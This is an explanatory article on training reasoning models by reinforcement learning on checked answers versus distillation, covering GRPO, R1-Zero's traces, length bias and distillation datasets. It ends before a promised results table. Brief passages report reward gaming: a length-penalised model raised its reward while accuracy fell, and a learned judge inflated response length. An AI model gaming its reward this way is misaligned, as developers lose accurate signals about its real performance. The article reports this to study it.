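# Reinforcement learning and distillation as ways to train reasoning models, and the reasoning traces each produces

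## What a reasoning trace is and the two ways of training one

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. Many papers call this text a chain of thought. A trace may be one line long for an easy sum and thousands of words long for a competition problem. Developers train models to write traces in two main ways. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In distillation, the model learns to reproduce solutions written by a stronger model. The two methods tend to produce different traces, though most strong models have been trained with some form of both.

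### Tokens, base models and post-training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If x is the question and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product of these steps:

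π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Post-Training*).

Developers first train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text well, but nothing in that objective makes it follow a user's instructions (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each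 response receives a score, and training raises the probability of the responses that scored well.

The scorer can be a second neural network trained on human preferences, which is how developers made chat assistants helpful, or a short program. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about such training runs, Verma (2026) distinguishes the training methods by what a model learns from each: form from SFT, taste from preference training, and judgment from verifiable rewards.

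### How a model marks off its trace from its answer

The model needs some way to mark where the trace ends and the answer begins. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a prompt template that instructs the model to put its reasoning between opening and closing "think" tags and its result between "answer" tags. Part of the reward in training depended only on whether the model used the "think" tags properly.

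OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use named channels instead. OpenAI's (2025) format guide for them puts the trace in a channel called "analysis" and the answer in one called "final". In the guide's example, a model asked for the sum of 2 and 2 restates the question in the analysis channel and adds "Simple arithmetic. Provide answer." It then gives the sum in the final channel. The model switches channels with special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure and no linguistic content.

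Everything between those markers is ordinary generated text. OpenAI's guide prints a similar exchange as a list of token numbers, and the digit 2 is token 17 in both the trace and the answer, while the plus sign is 659 in both. Only the markers come from a separate range, above 200,000. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) writes of traces in general that "they really are just text" and explains that a parser detects the marker and sends whatever follows into a separate stream.

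Training, then, teaches a model to keep its scratch work in the part of the output meant for it, but the model can still put it elsewhere. Ronacher reports that some older models, with their thinking mode switched off, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool and discarded the output. Training also shapes how much a model reasons. For example, gpt-oss has learned to write more or less reasoning depending on whether a line in the system prompt sets the effort to low, medium or high.

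### From prompting to training

Models wrote reasoning traces before anyone trained them to do so on a large scale. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (January 2022) put a few worked examples before the question, without changing the model. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When they also showed the working, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the technique more than doubled the scores of the largest models tested. It didn't help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps.

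A few months later, Kojima et al. (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples were optional. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then asked for the answer in a second prompt. This raised the accuracy of one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier arithmetic set.

Some groups were already training models on right answers in 2022 and 2023. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert follows this work through several small systems to Tülu 3, the 2024 project he worked on that coined the term RLVR. He says the early systems did not catch on because they never reached the necessary scale, or because they got better at mathematics but worse at other tasks.

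OpenAI's o1 changed that in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and its accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time spent on each question. By then the best models did so well on GSM8K that OpenAI no longer considered it informative. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model not trained this way. OpenAI did not describe the algorithm in the announcement, and it showed users a summary instead of the raw trace.

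DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with open weights, readable traces and a report describing the method. To make a sibling model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a base model, skipped SFT, and ran reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers and correct formatting. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The report also describes smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, so both methods were public from that month on.

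### The two methods on one arithmetic problem

The cafeteria problem is far too easy for a current model, but it illustrates both methods well. Suppose a weak model attempts it four times under RLVR. Each attempt, including both the trace and the answer, is called a rollout. A program extracts the final number from each rollout and compares it with the correct answer, 9.

| Attempt | Trace | Answer | Reward |
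|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 23 − 20 = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 23 − 20 = 4, then 4 + 6 = 9 | 9 | 1 |

Training now makes the text of A, B and D more likely and, in the common algorithms, the text of C less likely. GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, does this by comparing each reward with the average reward in its group. The process then repeats on this problem and thousands of others. Nobody tells the model how to solve the problem, and A and B get the same reward even though they use different methods.

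Attempt D earns that reward too, despite two mistakes that happen to cancel, because an outcome reward depends on the final answer alone. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces behind correct answers from a prompted model and found that two had reached the right number by coincidence. Errors don't cancel on most problems, so bad arithmetic should become less common over a long training run, but on this problem D and A receive the same reward.

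Distillation starts from a finished solution. A stronger model, the teacher, writes something like: "The cafeteria had 23 apples. It used 20, which leaves 3. It bought 6 more, so there are 9." Developers may check the answer and discard the solution if it is wrong. They then train the student model on the solution with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At each position the student predicts the next token, and training raises the probability of the token the teacher wrote. This applies to the words and punctuation as well as the numbers, so the student learns the teacher's phrasing along with its arithmetic.

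Wang and colleagues show that one formula covers both cases. In simplified form, each update to the model follows the average, over all tokens in the training text, of

weight × ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

where the gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the token more probable. In SFT the weight is 1 for every token. In the simplest kind of reinforcement on checked answers, the weight is 1 if the attempt ended in the right answer and 0 if it didn't. So the methods differ in where the weight comes from and in who wrote the text, and the machinery underneath is much the same.

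### On-policy and off-policy text

Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just written, and off-policy when the text comes from somewhere else. The four attempts in the table are on-policy for the model that wrote them, while the teacher's paragraph about the apples is off-policy for the student.

This determines which situations the model practises. Suppose the model always leaves out the step of adding the 6 apples that the cafeteria bought, and answers 3. Under RLVR, every attempt earns 0, so there is no success to reinforce. The teacher's paragraph contains the missing step, so off-policy training can show the student a step it would hardly ever have produced alone. Zhao and colleagues count this among the main strengths of off-policy learning.

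Suppose a student trained on many clean solutions later writes 23 − 20 = 4. If the teacher never makes this mistake, its solutions contain no example of what to do next. On-policy training covers such cases because the model's own attempts contain its mistakes, and an attempt in which the model corrects the 4 is more likely to be rewarded.

The boundary between on-policy and off-policy training is a little blurry in practice. To save time when training R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at once and split them into 16 batches, updating the model after each one. By the last batch, the model had changed 15 times, so the attempts were slightly out of date. People still call this on-policy. Zhao and colleagues warn against confusing this distinction with the one between offline and online learning, which concerns whether the training data is fixed or keeps growing.

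Training can be on-policy without being RLVR. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates an attempt and the teacher model scores each token, so the student learns from the teacher while training on its own text.

### The sense in which there are two camps

Lambert writes that the core training step for a reasoning model is traditionally either a large reinforcement learning run or a large SFT run on the outputs of a model that has already been through one. These are two camps of methods rather than of companies, since DeepSeek uses both. It trained R1 by reinforcement learning, after a small amount of SFT, and distilled it into smaller models. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that, for its 2026 models, the company trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, each by SFT and then reinforcement learning, and merged them into one model through on-policy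 distillation. Zhao and colleagues find such combinations common among strong systems.

Distillation also tends to depend on earlier reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares open-weight reasoning models by how developers trained them. Open-R1, a public reproduction effort, trained one model by SFT alone, on 350,000 checked traces that R1 wrote. Several other open projects use QwQ-32B, which the Qwen team trained with reinforcement learning, as the teacher. In such cases, the student copies a style of reasoning that an earlier model found by trial and error.

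This complicates any comparison. R1 and the Open-R1 model differ in size and base model as well as in their last stage of training, and their traces have a common origin. Similarities between the traces may therefore come from copying, and the training method is only one of several possible reasons for any differences.

### What there is to compare

Research on the two methods often discusses several properties of traces. The simplest is length, which grew steadily in R1-Zero's responses during training though no one asked for it. Style covers the wording and habits of a trace, such as stopping to check a step. At one point in the same run, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. The range of solutions is the variety of approaches a model produces over many attempts, like the two orders of calculation in attempts A and B. Legibility is how easily a person or another model can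 follow the trace. R1-Zero's traces had poor legibility, and some mixed English and Chinese.

The last property, causal importance, is how much the final answer depends on the trace's content. In Attempt D, the trace arrives at 4 + 6 = 10 but the answer is 9, so something other than the written steps must have produced it. Wei and colleagues ran an early test of causal importance with prompted models. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, or wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning at all. For those models and problems, reasoning helped only when it was written in words before the answer.

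## How reinforcement learning on checked answers shapes a trace

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores the final answer and, in some recipes, the format of the response. Training the model to make right answers more likely also changes, as a side effect, the trace's length, its wording and how often the model stops to check a step. These changes depend on details of the algorithm and on what the base model could already write.

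### One training step of GRPO

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each training step for R1-Zero used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each question, and a program checked the answers. Each rollout then received an advantage, a number that compares its reward with those of the other rollouts for the same question:

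advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct rollout's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The 4 positive numbers and the 12 negative ones add up to zero. Other success rates give different values:

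| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Training pushes the model strongly toward a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure. If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO that discards such groups.

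An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), instead makes this comparison using a second network trained to predict the final reward from a partial response. In the supplement to its *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek argues that such predictions are especially hard for long traces, because the model may later contradict what it has already written. GRPO needs no second network, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers usually sample far more rollouts per question with it, since a rollout's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

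The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in the rest. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. Leaving out the averaging over tokens and rollouts, GRPO maximizes

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

where A is the advantage and the clip function holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 0.10. Once training has raised that to 0.12, the first part of the expression stops growing, so the token gets no further push until the model writes new rollouts. In a wrong rollout, the push stops at 0.08. The limit is there because the later updates from each batch of attempts rely on slightly out-of-date text. For R1, DeepSeek set the limit very loosely, with an ε of 10. It had found that a low value cut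 off the learning signal for many tokens and could hurt performance.

The last term penalizes KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model. For each token, GRPO estimates it as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability divided by the current one. The estimate is 0 when the two agree. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.20, q is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. DeepSeek multiplied this by a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training, so the penalty slowed R1-Zero's drift without tying it to its base model. Some later recipes, including the one in *Reasoning Curriculum*, omit the penalty to encourage exploration.

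### One score for every token

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes. When 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, every token in a correct one gets +1.73, whether it belongs to the decisive step, a stray "okay", a needless repetition or a harmless slip. In the cafeteria problem, three of the four attempts ended in the right answer, so every token in those three gets +0.58. The false line "23 − 20 = 4" in attempt D therefore gets the same advantage as the true line "23 − 20 = 3" in attempt A.

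Averaging removes some of these accidents. Suppose "hmm" appears in 2 of the 4 correct rollouts and 6 of the 12 wrong ones. The upward pushes total 2 × 1.73 and the downward pushes 6 × 0.58, so they cancel. The word becomes more common only if it appears disproportionately in correct rollouts. That often happens by chance in a single group, but these imbalances should mostly even out over thousands of questions.

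Averaging can't remove a habit that accompanies success without causing it. If a model tends to write "let me double-check" when a solution is already going well, training will reinforce the phrase whether or not the check ever catches an error, because the reward depends only on the outcome.

### What happened to R1-Zero

R1-Zero is a good test of these effects because DeepSeek started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and rewarded only accuracy and format, with equal weight. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 1.6 passes through the questions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the final model scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer among 16 attempts. The gains from training came mainly on hard problems. On MATH, which has competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the first three levels soon reached 90% to 95%, while on the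 hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90%.

R1-Zero's traces grew to about eight times the length of its base model's. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran both models on the same 500 MATH questions. The average correct response went from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206. DeepSeek attributes the growth to the model's own adaptation, but at step 8,200 it also doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped.

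The best-known change is a sudden increase in the word "wait". While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and then started again from the original equation. According to the *Nature* supplement, the word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning a particular form of reflection at a particular stage. The spikes began at about the time DeepSeek raised the length limit, which may have contributed.

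DeepSeek also counted ten reflective words, including "but", "however", "check" and "mistake", and found 5 to 7 times as many as at the start of training. Responses in Liu and colleagues' sample became about 8 times as long, which suggests that reflective words as a group became no denser, though the comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different samples. "Wait" is an exception because it was almost absent at the start.

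R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning, and DeepSeek suspects the mixing came from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language.

### Whether self-checking came from the reward alone

DeepSeek's supplement gives reasons to think that R1-Zero's base model already had the habit of self-checking, although DeepSeek presents it as something the model developed by itself once it had the right incentives. Nobody showed R1-Zero examples of self-checking after pretraining. DeepSeek built the pretraining data from ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning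 trace data".

Liu and colleagues looked for the habit in several base models by sampling their answers to 500 MATH questions and searching for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again". They left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives, and used another language model to confirm the matches. Nearly all the base models reflected on their work at least sometimes, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which wrote in one response, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

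R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but this didn't reliably improve its answers. For each question on which R1-Zero had shown some reflection, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This doesn't prove that reflection is useless, since a model may reflect most when an attempt is already going wrong.

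DeepSeek tested whether RLVR works without leaked reasoning traces in the model's earlier training data by applying it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. RLVR can evidently improve reasoning in a model that has never seen a reasoning model's output. These scores can't establish where self-checking comes from, however, because the model could also have learned it from textbooks and forum posts in which people correct themselves.

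The most detailed evidence on origins is from October 2026. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, followed the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 runs that, like R1-Zero's, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, choosing base models that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens, and no other opener such as "hmm" or "hold on" took its place. Results were quite different for models that already used the word:

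| Model before reinforcement learning | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after | MATH-500 accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 0 → under 0.01 | 10.8% → 91.4% |
| Qwen3-4B (General-Reasoner, the one exception) | under 0.01 → 0.29 | 71.2% → 79.0% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3% → 84.9% |
| MiMo-7B | 4.95 → 6.62 | 65.8% → 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, first fine-tuned to write "wait" | 7.52 → 0 | 41.0% → 77.6% |

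OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage, so we can trace when "wait" became common. It occurred about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and about 4 times after midtraining, a later stage in which the developers included reasoning traces. The model therefore already used the word before reinforcement learning, which then multiplied its frequency. R1-Zero probably fits the same pattern as OLMo-3 and MiMo, because Liu and colleagues found "wait" in its base model's output.

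Amplification isn't automatic, either. When Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, "wait" became slightly less common. In the last row of the table, they taught a small model to use the word with 512 example traces, and reinforcement learning then eliminated it completely while accuracy nearly doubled. Many of that model's early responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, so Kou and colleagues repeated the test with a higher limit, but the word still disappeared.

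These experiments cover models of up to 32 billion parameters on English mathematics. They track a word, so they can miss checking that a model does without saying so. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, saw this in a small Qwen model. It first wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later in training it just tried combinations until it found the right one.

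Scale may matter too. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained base models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The smaller model needed a hand-designed reward to structure and verify its work, while the larger one did both without it. The larger model's traces also included phrases like "brain fart" and "nailed it", which the researchers suspect came from internet forums in the pretraining data. They conclude that reinforcement learning can't supply a technique entirely missing from pretraining.

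So the reward probably didn't create R1-Zero's self-checking, but it may have made the checks more useful. To test this in OLMo-3, Kou and colleagues gave the model correct solution steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the passages with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%, so the model reacted to errors much more often, with a slight increase in false alarms.

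*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) divides a reasoning model's work into proposing solutions and deciding whether to keep or revise them. It argues that an outcome reward improves the decisions, while imitating reflective text mostly doesn't. Consistent with this, *First Try Matters* (2025) found that fine-tuning on more traces with corrected mistakes hardly improved a model's ability to correct its own mistakes.

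### Why some base models improve and others stall

If RLVR mainly amplifies what a model already does, the base model should matter a lot. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identically for 250 steps, using PPO instead of GRPO. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

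The researchers looked for four habits in the traces: verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. The Qwen base model showed all four more often than Llama. Qwen's scores began rising sharply around step 30, as its responses grew longer and it verified and backtracked more.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the team fine-tuned Llama on example solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the examples to display chosen habits. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen after reinforcement learning. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help. Llama did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer, as long as the examples displayed the habits.

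Reinforcement learning then strengthened verification and backtracking in the Llama model that had seen all four habits, and weakened the other two. The shared advantage explains this change, because it reinforces the habits common in successful rollouts and makes the rest less frequent. The result comes from one game and two small models, and working backward might well persist in a task where it succeeds more often.

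A model's existing knowledge also limits what reinforcement learning can do, because a model that never reaches a right answer earns no reward. When Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics problems, its average score over five tests rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. With extra pretraining on mathematical web text beforehand, the score rose from 6.0% to 14.8%. After further pretraining on question-and-answer text, the model started lowest, at 0.1%, but reached 20.7%.

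DeepSeek had a similar experience before R1-Zero, when its early runs with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models failed to make meaningful progress on the AIME. The models tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large base model, though its later success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that the right pretraining can partly make up for size.

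### How the averaging rule changes trace length

Longer traces can help a model reach the right answer, but part of the growth in length may come from how the loss is averaged. The original form of GRPO averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, which divides each response's advantage by its length. Each token in a wrong answer is therefore penalized less when the answer is longer. With an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.0058 in a 100-token wrong answer, but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. Among correct answers, short ones get a stronger positive push per token.

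Liu and colleagues proposed a fix called Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. When they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same. The team found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, so it may have affected many early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero.

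It's less clear how much this bias explains why R1-Zero's answers grew longer. The bias should lengthen wrong answers and shorten right ones, but in R1-Zero both became about eight times as long. Training that lengthens wrong answers could also lengthen right ones, since a model can't predict which attempts will fail. Still, such a large increase in the length of right answers suggests that longer reasoning also earned more reward.

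Later measurements mostly show a modest bias. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to 100 school-level problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right answers stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong answers on length roughly cancel out in GRPO. It finds a stronger bias in GSPO, a variant that computes the probability ratio for a whole response.

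By 2026, most reinforcement learning libraries had switched to a different rule, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026). They add up the loss over every token in the group and divide by the total token count, so each token has equal weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that this rule has a bias of its own. If the 4 correct rollouts are each 500 tokens long and the 12 wrong ones are each 1,000, the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones by two to one, even though the advantages add up to zero.

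Tang and colleagues also removed the division by length, but they did it to make traces longer. In a test on their 104-billion-parameter model, traces grew without the division and stayed flat with it. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, though both results could be correct. Without the division, a long rollout carries more total weight than a short one, which encourages length if the long rollouts in a group are mostly right and discourages it if they are mostly wrong. The balance will vary with the model and the difficulty of the problems.

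The growth in trace length that Tang and colleagues saw was partly waste. Traces kept getting longer even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt, which they call "length inertia". Doubling the response limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made responses nearly twice as long with hardly any gain in reward. In one run, responses grew still longer because the format reward didn't require them to end after the answer, and the model went on to produce endless garbled text.

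The KL penalty can also affect response length. PPO usually subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer response accumulates a larger total. DeepSeek suggests that this may keep responses shorter, and GRPO avoids this effect by putting the penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

Trained models can still adjust the length of their traces to the problem. R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1, under 7,000 for the easier problems in a set of 2024 mathematics contests, and over 18,000 for the hardest. But R1 also went through several other training stages, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

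### Length penalties

Developers can also make length part of the reward. The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount per token, but this can sharply reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a GRPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in which a right answer added 1 to the reward and each token subtracted 0.005. Within 50 steps, the average response to GSM8K's school-level problems shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

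Training increased the model's reward even though accuracy fell by 18 points. On those figures, the average reward rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 at the start to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 at the end, because the penalty for tokens fell by more than accuracy did.

*ExpThink* (2026) varied the length penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter model by changing the reward for correct but overlong answers. With a reward of 0, the same as for a wrong answer, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell to 7.9%. With a reward of 0.5, accuracy was 28.8% and responses averaged 5,350 tokens. Raising the reward to 0.7 improved accuracy on most tests by 2 to 7 points but made responses over 50% longer.

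Length penalties can work better when they target particular steps. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole trace cut the average length from 9,988 tokens to 5,146 and barely changed accuracy. An adaptive penalty that varied by step cut it to 4,367 tokens and gave the best average accuracy of the versions tested. A fixed penalty on every step produced the shortest traces but seriously hurt performance on hard problems.

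Responses can also grow longer when the reward comes from a learned judge instead of an answer check, because the judge may score longer responses higher. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO with such a judge doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length on a chat test, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A method that rescales rewards within each group kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

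Tang and colleagues controlled trace length without an explicit penalty. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, they collected the model's shortest correct traces, trimmed the redundant parts and retrained the base model on them. They then resumed reinforcement learning with the division by length restored. In a final stage, they sorted questions into three levels of difficulty, each with its own token limit and system prompt, so users could choose how much reasoning they wanted. On the 2026 AIME, the model scored 68.8% on the low setting with responses averaging 2,353 tokens, 90.8% on medium with 8,085, and 91.4% on high with 20,817. The high setting helped more on HMMT February 2026, a harder contest, where it raised accuracy from 74.1% on medium to 78.4%.

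## How distillation trains a student on a teacher's traces

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that a model already sometimes finds. Distillation avoids this limit because a teacher model writes the solutions. Developers collect problems, sample traces from the teacher for each one, discard the bad traces and train the student on the rest with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### Building the dataset

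*DeepSeek-R1* describes the best-known dataset of this kind. DeepSeek gathered problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic, sampled several responses to each, and kept only the correct ones. Where a simple rule couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, compared the response with a reference answer. The teacher's output was sometimes chaotic, so DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks.

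This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples for other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. The full dataset had 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. Mathematics was the largest category, with 395,285 samples, and code samples were the longest, averaging 7,436 tokens. The teacher for the reasoning samples was a checkpoint from partway through R1's training, since DeepSeek used the same dataset to train R1.

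Filtering affects what the student can learn. It removes problems the teacher never solves, and it usually keeps a trace with a mistake only if the teacher recovered from it. A filter that checks only the final answer would still keep attempt D from the cafeteria problem, in which two errors cancel.

### The loss on three tokens

Training minimizes the student's cross-entropy on the teacher's text, which is low when the student gives high probability to each token that the teacher wrote. For a question x and a teacher's response y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the loss is

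loss = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

The response includes the trace and the answer. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often cut traces off at a length limit, typically 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

Suppose the teacher's solution to the cafeteria problem contains the words "which leaves 3", and the student assigns these three tokens the probabilities below. The last column shows how strongly training pushes on each token's raw score, the number the model converts into a probability.

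| Teacher's token | Student's probability p | Loss, −log p | Push, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| which | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| leaves | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The total loss is 3.22. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90, the loss falls to 1.67, and the student's chance of writing the whole phrase rises from 4% to about 19%.

Most of the loss comes from the word "which", although "so 3 remain" would have been equally correct arithmetic. The student already assigned the number a fairly high probability, so training on the number changes the student least. Cross-entropy has no separate term for reasoning, so a student that reasons well in its own words still has a high loss until it adopts the teacher's wording.

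### A target for every token, but no practice

Distillation gives the student far more detailed feedback than an outcome reward does. DeepSeek's dataset contains roughly 4.3 billion tokens, each with its own target, whereas RLVR gives a 5,000-token rollout a single score.

The targets are also useful from the first training step. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* that the cross-entropy loss always carries information about the correct response, even when the student has no chance of finding it alone. They see this as one reason distillation has worked better than RLVR on small models.

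The drawback is that the student trains only on the teacher's text but later has to continue from its own, so it gets no practice at recovering from mistakes the teacher never makes. After a slip like the earlier 23 − 20 = 4, it may carry on from the wrong result in the teacher's confident style.

Long solutions make this worse. If each line of a 100-line solution has a 1% chance of containing an unfamiliar error, the chance of finishing without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After the first such error, the student is working from text unlike its training data, so further errors may become more likely.

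The problem is probably smaller with reasoning traces than with clean textbook solutions, because traces include false starts and corrections. In one of DeepSeek's published samples, the teacher derives a formula, writes "Wait, that seems too simplified" and goes back over its steps. A student can learn from this to check doubtful results. But the mistakes in the data are the teacher's, and a much weaker student will make different ones. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch directly by having the teacher score text that the student wrote.

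### The R1-distilled models

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models, four from the Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on its dataset for two to three passes. It did not apply reinforcement learning to them, although it expected that this would improve them substantially. The table compares them with R1 and with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains recent programming-contest problems. All scores are percentages for a single attempt.

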